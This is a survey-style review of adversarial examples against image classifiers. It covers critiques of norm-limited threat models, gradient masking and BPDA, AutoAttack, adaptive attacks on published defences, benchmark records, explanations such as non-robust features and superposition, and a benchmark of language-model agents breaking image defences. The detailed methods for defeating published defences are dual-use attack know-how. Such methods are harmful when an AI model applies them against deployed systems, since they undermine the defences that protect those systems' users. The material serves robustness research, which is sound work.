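All these results concern an attacker who is given a random test image and may change each pixel by at most ε. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers face these limits and could not find one. The real attackers they describe have more freedom. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. Spammers who put their text in images make each image from scratch. The most popular motivating example was a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and always works.

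They also described an attack in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. By Mądry and colleagues' figures, this would take about eight tries on average against the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network and about 21 against the ordinary one, so robust training makes this attack easier. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the others about how much this matters. He argued that the choice of network should depend on an estimate of how often attackers will be present. By the figures for the wide networks, the PGD-trained one is right more often overall if at least 16% of inputs come from an attacker using 20-step PGD at this budget.

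Gilmer and colleagues then attacked the PGD-trained MNIST network under a different rule: a person must still recognise the digit. Their attack could freely change any pixel more than two pixels from a bright stroke, and it reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, after a median of six attempts and without any knowledge of the network. Mądry and colleagues had never claimed resistance to such changes. But Gilmer and colleagues recall that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had proposed norm limits as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to other problems, and that the best solutions so far had not carried over.

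Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry and Goodfellow, defend the toy problem as a minimum test, since a network that fails it will almost certainly fail realistic attacks. They also value it as a measure of how far machine vision is from human vision, a use unrelated to attackers. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised comparison of defences, likewise calls robustness to small norm-limited changes necessary but not sufficient. A clear definition also has practical benefits. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) notes that papers on classifiers define robustness consistently, and without that agreement nobody could have compared FGSM training with PGD training or shown that distillation had failed.

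The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Gilmer and colleagues were criticizing papers that claim to improve security. High accuracy against attacks with a small ℓ∞ budget is weak evidence of improved security, though low accuracy is still good evidence that a network doesn't see images as people do. Accuracy also depends on the chosen ε. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3, lost accuracy sharply just above that value. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) therefore argues, as Biggio and Roli had, for measuring accuracy over the whole range of budgets.

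## Testing defences after projected gradient descent, 2018–2026

Mądry and colleagues hoped that a network which withstood PGD would also withstand every other gradient attack, so that testing a defence would only require running PGD and reporting the remaining accuracy. This was nearly right for networks trained against PGD, which lost only a few more percentage points of accuracy to later attacks. It was badly wrong for many other defences, because PGD can only increase the loss when it has a useful gradient to follow.

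### Gradients that lead nowhere

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. It had already made the small malware networks of 2013 and the distilled networks of 2015 look safe. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied the masking that follows from a defence's design, as opposed to the kind that a network learns during one-step training. They describe three forms:

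- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step with jumps, such as rounding, or because of numerical error.
- Stochastic gradients differ from one run to the next, because the defence randomises the image or the network.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a long loop of computations before classifying. The chain rule multiplies so many factors that the product becomes practically zero or enormous.

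Thermometer encoding is a defence that shatters gradients by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, while raising it to 0.71 changes the seventh digit from 0 to 1. The encoding's slope is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to move in.

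The remedy of Athalye and colleagues, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), uses two functions. On the forward pass the attack runs the real defence, so it sees the network's true output. On the backward pass, where the program computes the gradient, it substitutes a smoother function that behaves similarly. For the thermometer they used

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1) for each threshold k/10

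which turns 0.66 into 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding these numbers up gives back the real code. (The paper has them rounded down, which is a slip.) The six non-zero entries now have a slope of 1, so the attack has a direction again. The direction is only roughly right, and the attack may need more steps.

An attack can use an even simpler substitute against defences that clean up an image before classifying it, such as JPEG compression. Because the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attack computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the original, as if cleaning had left the image unchanged.

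Athalye and colleagues attacked randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation. One such defence randomly resized each ImageNet photograph and padded it with zeros. Its designers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Averaging reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, even though an attack counted as successful only if the network mislabelled the image in all ten trials.

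When a defence runs a long loop on an image before classifying it, the attacker can avoid computing gradients through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. This worked in principle against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. In practice, Defense-GAN finds the nearest image imperfectly, and its errors happen to disrupt the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) instead, which succeeded on only 45% of digits.

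"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested its attacks on all nine defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 allows each pixel value to change by up to about eight grey levels, and the ℓ2 budgets are root mean square changes per pixel value.

| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy left |
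| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Detection by distances to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Random removal of hidden units | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend (clean-up by a generative model) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
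| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues counted six of those as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. Including the detector is slightly unfair, since its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence.

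Adversarial training held up because it does not hide the gradient. It produces an ordinary network with unusual weights. Attacks on it succeed on about half the images, no more often than Mądry and colleagues had reported. Cascade adversarial training, which takes some of its attacked images from a previously trained network, also performed as claimed, but the claim was weaker. Its designers had reported only 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015, where PGD training gives over 70%.

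Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of gradient masking that a tester can look for. One gradient step may work better than many. An attack that never uses the gradient may beat one that does, or random sampling may find errors that the gradient attack misses. Accuracy may stop falling as the perturbation budget grows, or stay above zero when the budget is unlimited, even though an attacker who can change the whole image can always succeed. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had shown one of these symptoms in its designers' own results, where at ε = 0.031 it kept 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images made using another network. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against an attack that barely worked.

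### Step size and loss

PGD can also fail on a network with good gradients if the tester sets it up badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined a group of CIFAR-10 networks that vote together, whose designers had reported 48% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.01. The designers had used ten steps of ε/10. Ten such steps move a pixel by at most ε, so a pixel that starts at −ε can never get past its original value. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three random starts per image to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, reduced it to 0%.

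Attacks can also fail because they use cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Its gradient can round to zero when the network is very confident, as it did after defensive distillation. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) describe a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues for which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. As with defensive distillation, dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the attack work.

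Carlini and Wagner's logit margin avoids most of this trouble, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divided the margin by another difference of logits:

ratio loss = −(right label's logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the correct label has a logit of 9 and the next two classes have 4 and 1, the ratio loss is −5/8. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the ratio loss at −5/8, while the plain margin grows from 5 to 500.

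They also automated the step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and reviews its progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. On 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, changing the loss lowered average accuracy more than automating the step size did. The most successful fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the ratio loss, while Auto-PGD left 54.00% and 48.53%.

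### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack, which leaves the tester no settings to choose:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the ratio loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong label and also tries nine of them.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the network's scores, uses no gradient and stops after 5,000 queries.

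An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Some of the results follow, as percentages of images still labelled correctly under ℓ∞ budgets.

| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-trained, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| PGD-trained, MNIST, 0.3 | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
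| Atzmon's, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang's, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The top two rows are the 2017 networks of Mądry and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack was three points below the figure that Croce and Hein list as reported, and less than two points below the 45.8% in the original paper. The strongest attack on the MNIST network was the one that uses no gradient. This is a symptom of gradient masking and is consistent with the brightness thresholds that the network had learned. The fourth row, a network by Pang and colleagues, shows how much a single attack can overstate a network's robustness. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while two other attacks left none.

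AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of 48 out of 49 deterministic models, 13 of them by more than ten points and eight by more than 30. For the other model, its result was within 0.03 points of that from a PGD test with 180 restarts, which needed much more computation. Using averaged gradients, AutoAttack also lowered the scores of all nine randomised models tested. Several defences that had been reported as stronger than the 2017 network turned out to be weaker.

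### Attacks fitted to the defence

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, and the k-winners-take-all defence shows why passing it isn't enough. Each layer of this network passes on only its k largest outputs, so a tiny change to the image can change which units are active and make the loss jump. AutoAttack reduced one such network's accuracy to 18.5%. Tramèr and colleagues examined the loss near a few images and saw that it was made of small plateaus, so they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at every step of their attack. At ε = 8/255, this reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16%, compared with the 50% its designers had claimed.

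An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues built adaptive attacks on thirteen defences published at leading conferences, twelve of them for images, and got past all thirteen. Nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but they had often reused one that had worked on an earlier defence, or combined so many goals in one loss function that the search could not meet them all.

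One defence detected adversarial images by adding random noise and checking whether the logits shifted unusually. This check catches attacks that minimise the change to the image because they stop at the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the label. It catches PGD for the opposite reason, because PGD makes the network abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Once they also averaged over the noise, every attack at ε = 8/255 fooled the classifier and evaded the detector, although the defence's designers had reported catching 71.4%.

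Another defence used a separate detector for each class, trained against PGD, and rejected an image if the detector for its predicted class gave a low score. Tramèr and colleagues, who at first expected the defence to hold, found only one flaw, which was in how its designers had tested it. The designers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors, although an attacker needs to fool only one. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, accuracy at ε = 8/255 fell from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another. The second version kept some robustness, but less than ordinary PGD training gives.

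ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, also did worse when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training did alone. The combination kept 32% accuracy at ε = 8/255, compared with over 40% for the same type of network without ME-Net. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training was probably too weak.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their adaptive attacks and concluded that such attacks cannot be automated. RobustBench, the leaderboard for these defences, ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy found by AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. *RobustBench* invites adaptive attacks so that designers don't simply tune their defences to AutoAttack.

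### The best scores

AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), BETA, an attack with a different design, matched AutoAttack on the leading CIFAR-10 models, which is some evidence that the models' robustness scores are not much too high. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, one of AutoAttack's component attacks, because it added nothing on the models tested there.

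On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack has risen from 44.04% for the 2017 network to 59.53% for a 2019 network trained on extra data, and 70.69% for the best entry of early 2023. The highest figure is 73.71%, for a network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which reaches 93.68% on clean images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still lists that network first in June 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on the leaderboard at this budget, none newer than 2024. That could mean that progress has stalled or that people have stopped submitting models.

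The record-holding network was still trained with PGD, using ten steps per image, but on a larger scale. Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic images from generative models to CIFAR-10's 50,000, and training took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The network's accuracy is still 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. Its clean accuracy is about six points below that of the best ordinary networks, which reach nearly 100%.

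The researchers estimated that larger models and more training data would not close the gap. They trained models of eight sizes on up to 100 million images of varying quality, fitted curves to the results, and found that robust accuracy should level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as the record network used. The 90% estimate deserves some caution because it extends the curves far beyond the data.

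They then had three members of the team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked images that their network got wrong. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. By their criteria, 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original class, and some of these looked like the wrong class to people too. Excluding those 727 raises the network's score to 79.49%. Three colleagues are a tiny sample, but the result suggests that changes within a budget of 8/255, which researchers chose because such changes should not matter to a person, sometimes do matter on images this small.

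Classifiers are still harder to defend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, an adversarially trained ImageNet network fell from 63.4% accuracy on clean images to 27.6% under attack, with ℓ∞ perturbations limited to 4/255, half the limit used for CIFAR-10. Later networks have done better.

### AI agents that attack defences

Language models can now do part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues did by hand. To test this ability, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* from published image defences. They searched over 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. After a few hours' effort on each, they could run the code from only 46 papers, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a teaching course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255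 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, or 0.3 for MNIST. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

The agent runs the defence, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM, then extends FGSM to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, got 31 of the 51 real defences running, made 22 differentiable, got FGSM to work on 13 and broke 11. Old code caused much of the difficulty, since no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow. Masked gradients also caused problems. In one case the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with one it made up, the sum of the input pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. When masking stalled an attack, the agent never found the fix.

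The July 2025 version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports higher success rates. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the teaching examples. Such agents have since become much better at programming, so these figures are a lower bound on what they can do now. A model might have memorised published attacks on some of the defences, though giving the agent the attack paper hardly helped in the earlier tests. The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated was already too strong by July 2025.

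### Proof instead of attack

Every score so far is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. A certified defence also provides a lower limit, by proving for individual images that no change within the budget can alter the label. Some methods compute bounds on each layer's output. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and derives a guarantee from the share that receive the most common label. Obtaining these guarantees lowers accuracy, and in 2020 Croce and Hein judged certified defences not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. They were competitive on MNIST, where the most robust network in Croce and Hein's tests at ℓ∞ 0.3 had been trained for certification and had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack left it with 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

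## Explanations of why small changes fool accurate classifiers

From 2014, the usual explanation for why small changes fool accurate classifiers came from Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that a network behaves almost linearly, so tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up to a large change in its score. Later researchers found gaps in this explanation and proposed other causes, including overfitting, patterns in the data that people can't see, and the way networks pack many concepts into few units.

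### The tilt of the boundary

Tanay and Griffin found that enlarging images did not make a linear classifier easier to fool with small changes to each pixel. They doubted that extra pixels would help the attacker, even if small changes add up, because the ordinary score is also a sum over the pixels and can grow along with the attacker's shift. They enlarged the 3s and 7s in MNIST from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, interpolating the new pixels and adding slight noise, and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. This is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, although the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

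This test favours the objection. Interpolated pixels nearly copy their neighbours, so the spread of ordinary scores grows as fast as the attacker's shift. Extra pixels help an attacker only if they vary somewhat independently of the others.

A linear classifier can have no adversarial examples even when its input images have many pixels. In Tanay and Griffin's toy problem, each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class gives weights near zero to the left half and nearly equal weights to the right half. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and then a person would be unsure of the class too.

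Tanay and Griffin concluded that a classifier's fragility depends on how its boundary lies relative to the data. Real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values, and a boundary can separate the classes within that part while running close alongside it. Suppose inputs have two features, where x₁ is +1 or −1 depending on the class and x₂ is always 0. The sign of x₁ and the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ then both classify every real input correctly. The smallest change that reaches the boundary has length 1 for x₁ but only 1/√101, or about 0.1, for x₁ + 10x₂, and nearly all of that smaller change is in x₂, which never varies in the data.

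Tilting the boundary reduces accuracy only slightly, even if x₂ varies a little. In one calculation, the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of inputs.

They blamed overfitting for such tilts. They replaced 5% of the toy images with pure noise, and a support vector machine without regularisation still fitted every training image by using accidental differences between the noisy ones. Its weights ended up nearly perpendicular to the direction that really separates the classes. Faint changes that looked like random static, much like those that fool ImageNet networks, then fooled it. With regularisation, the boundary hardly tilted.

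Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks are fragile for the same reason, though they admitted nobody knew how to regularise them well enough to test this. If they are right, adversarial changes exploit accidental patterns in one training set, and training another network on those changes should not help it classify real images.

### Learning from adversarial images alone

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran an experiment that tests this prediction:

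1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, and run 100 steps of PGD to make the network choose it. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5, or about two grey levels per pixel value.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

They picked the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list, so a picture of a bird gets the label "cat" and a picture of a cat gets the label "deer". They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, using a perturbation budget of 3.

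| Images used for training | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine-class ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, targets set by the rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most surprising. The new CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label to 43.7% of test images and the rule's label to only 16.2%. A network that learned only from the visible content of those training images would call every bird a cat and get every test image wrong, so this one must have learned from the changes that PGD had made. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the changes on an adversarially trained network, the new network gave the correct label to 5.8% of images and the rule's label to 65.5%. The useful information therefore came from patterns that ordinary networks rely on and robust ones mostly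 don't.

To describe these patterns, Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" for any number f(x) that one can compute from an image, rather than just for a pixel value. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes and labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does under attack:

useful: average of y·f(x) > 0

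robustly useful: average of [ min over permitted δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) calls a feature's average agreement with the label its usefulness, and the average that remains after an attack its robust usefulness. Suppose a measure of ear shape has a usefulness of 0.6 and an attacker can lower it by 0.1, which leaves a robust usefulness of 0.5. If a measure of fine texture has a usefulness of 0.4 and the attacker can lower it by 1, its robust usefulness is −0.6, and it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both measures because it rewards anything that predicts the label.

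Good words are non-robust features that people can read. In the earlier made-up filter, "thanks" predicted legitimate mail, but a spammer could add it at will. An email version of the relabelling experiment would pad spam with good words, label it legitimate and train a new filter on it. The filter would learn that "thanks" indicates legitimate mail, which is true of ordinary mail. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment suggests that image classifiers also learn predictive features that an attacker can easily change, in patterns too faint for people to notice.

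They also tried to remove such patterns from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered its pixels until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of the original. They then trained a new network on the altered images without using any attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

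| Training | No attack | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data contain mostly robust features. This counts against any claim that a standard part of training, such as batch normalisation, makes networks fragile whatever the data. However, training on the rebuilt images recovered only part of the robustness, and making those images required an adversarially trained network.

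Non-robust features would also explain transferability. Two networks trained on the same task find the same predictive patterns, so a change that fakes a pattern for one network also fakes it for the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images relabelled by the rule. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those images.

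### The replies in Distill

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of six comments on the paper published by the online journal Distill in August 2019, Goh (2019) tested whether the attacks had planted faint robust features in the training images. They had when the targets were random. A linear classifier that could use only robust features, trained on those images, classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for ImageNet, and the corresponding one for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. When trained on the images relabelled by the rule, the linear classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, so leakage doesn't explain the more surprising result.

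*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the training set. He kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong and trained a new network on them with those wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on the test set. In another trial, a network trained on photographs of clothes, with labels supplied by a digit classifier, classified 91% of MNIST digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network's labels pass on what it has learned.

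In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that distillation takes place but argued that it supports their case, because the second network could not do well on real images unless the features it inherited were useful. The fixed rule strengthens their argument, because without PGD's changes the rule's labels would contain no information from the first network, and the second would learn to label birds as cats.

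Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced adversarial examples that behave like plain defects. His attack pushes one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten other networks, trained separately, on the right one. This steers the change away from patterns that the networks share. Nakkiran then tested the results on a freshly trained network, and also repeated the relabelling experiment with them, using the same fixed rule:

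| Attack and budget | Fools a new network | After relabelled training: correct label | After relabelled training: rule's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both attacks fooled their target network more than 98% of the time. Nakkiran's changes almost never fooled another network, and a new network trained on the changed examples learned almost nothing about the correct labels.

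A toy problem of his shows how such defects can arise. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. After a deep network had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 made it mislabel almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network. The problem is very close to Tanay and Griffin's toy problem with noisy images, and it shows that overfitting can make deep networks fragile, not only linear ones.

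Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that defects exist. They claimed that useful patterns cause some adversarial examples, so removing every defect would not make networks robust. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their account of transfer, since the examples from which networks learned nothing also failed to transfer.

They argued in their reply that networks learn more from the non-robust patterns than from the visible content, citing the 43.7% and 16.2%. Nakkiran's replication with PGD and an ℓ∞ budget found the opposite, with 23.7% for the non-robust patterns and 40.4% for the visible content. The preference seems to depend on the attack and its budget, though even 23.7% is far more than a network should get from images whose visible content always indicates the wrong class.

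Nakkiran also considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature empty. Any robust feature can be made fragile, without changing its value on real images, by adding a quantity that is zero on those images but that an attacker can change. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures. They point out that a mixture could not have produced their results, because an attack would change only the added quantity. The robust feature would still indicate the original class, so a network trained on the new labels would learn the wrong association.

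### More data and lower accuracy

According to Ilyas and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) traced fragility to a shortage of data. In their theoretical model, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows with √d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. Ilyas and colleagues regard this as a consequence of their own account, in which a robust classifier has to ignore some of the predictive patterns in each image, so it learns less from each example and needs more of them. The record CIFAR-10 network used vast amounts of synthetic data, which fits both views. But a shortage of data alone does not explain why a network can learn to recognise real cats from attacked pictures of birds.

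If a classifier's ordinary accuracy depends partly on non-robust features, giving them up should lower it. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness can conflict with accuracy in this way, and Ilyas and colleagues worked out a similar case in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution. When the input values are independent, the best weight for ordinary accuracy is each value's average in the class divided by its variance. Suppose one value has averages of ±1 in the two classes and a variance of 1, while a second has averages of ±0.1 and a variance of 0.001. The second value's averages are closer together, but it varies so little within each class that it predicts the class better, and it gets a weight of 100 while the first gets a weight of 1.

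Robust training in this model acts as if each variance s were larger:

s′ = s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. For λ = 10, the results are:

| Training | Weights | Accuracy without attack | Smallest ℓ2 change for an average input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1 and 100 | 99.95% | 0.11 |
| Robust | 0.84 and 0.90 | 87% | 0.75 |

The ordinary boundary is tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary, as Tanay and Griffin described. But here the tilt makes the classifier more accurate on new inputs, so it is not a mistake. Spam filtering involves the same trade-off, since ignoring good words protects a filter from padding but lets more ordinary spam through.

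Whether such a trade-off is unavoidable depends on the data. Ilyas and colleagues also describe two classes that a classifier could separate with perfect accuracy and robustness. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile boundary between them, while robust training finds the perfect one. More generally, if images of different classes lie more than twice the budget apart, a classifier can give every permitted variation of an image that image's label without conflict. Some of the loss of accuracy in robust networks may therefore come from too little data or a training method that misses the better solution. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) cites two papers in which adding unlabelled data reduced this loss.

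### Concepts that share directions

Gorton and Lewis look for the cause inside the network. Researchers who study how networks represent information often treat each concept, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 500 units has only 500 perpendicular directions. If it represents more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Reading off concept j then gives

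reading of j = a_j + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over the other concepts i

where aᵢ is how strongly concept i is present and vᵢ is its direction. In an ordinary image few concepts are present, so the sum stays small. An attacker can raise many of them slightly. If 100 concepts each overlap with j by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading. This is the sum from the linear explanation again, with concepts in place of pixels.

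Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 concepts into 20 units and reconstruct them. When the concepts were rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them in superposition, which generally made the networks easier to attack. Vulnerability dropped when concepts formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, perhaps because each then interfered with only one other. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. In one comparison, directions overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

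Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network, so researchers can only vary a network's robustness and look for changes in superposition. Gorton and Lewis compared ImageNet networks trained for different levels of robustness, using sparse autoencoders, programs that approximate a layer's activity with a few active concepts at a time. The approximations were more accurate for the robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but one follows from Ilyas and colleagues' account: a robust network ignores non-robust patterns, so there may simply be less to describe.

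Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied small linear networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence in the input. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct answer stayed the same. PGD's changes closely matched the direction they had calculated from the overlaps between feature directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the calculated direction is the gradient of the difference between two scores, which PGD roughly follows by design. Two other results are stronger evidence that interference causes the vulnerability. When the hidden layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When strong correlations in the training data forced separately trained networks into the same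 arrangement of directions, 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5% when the data left the arrangement free.

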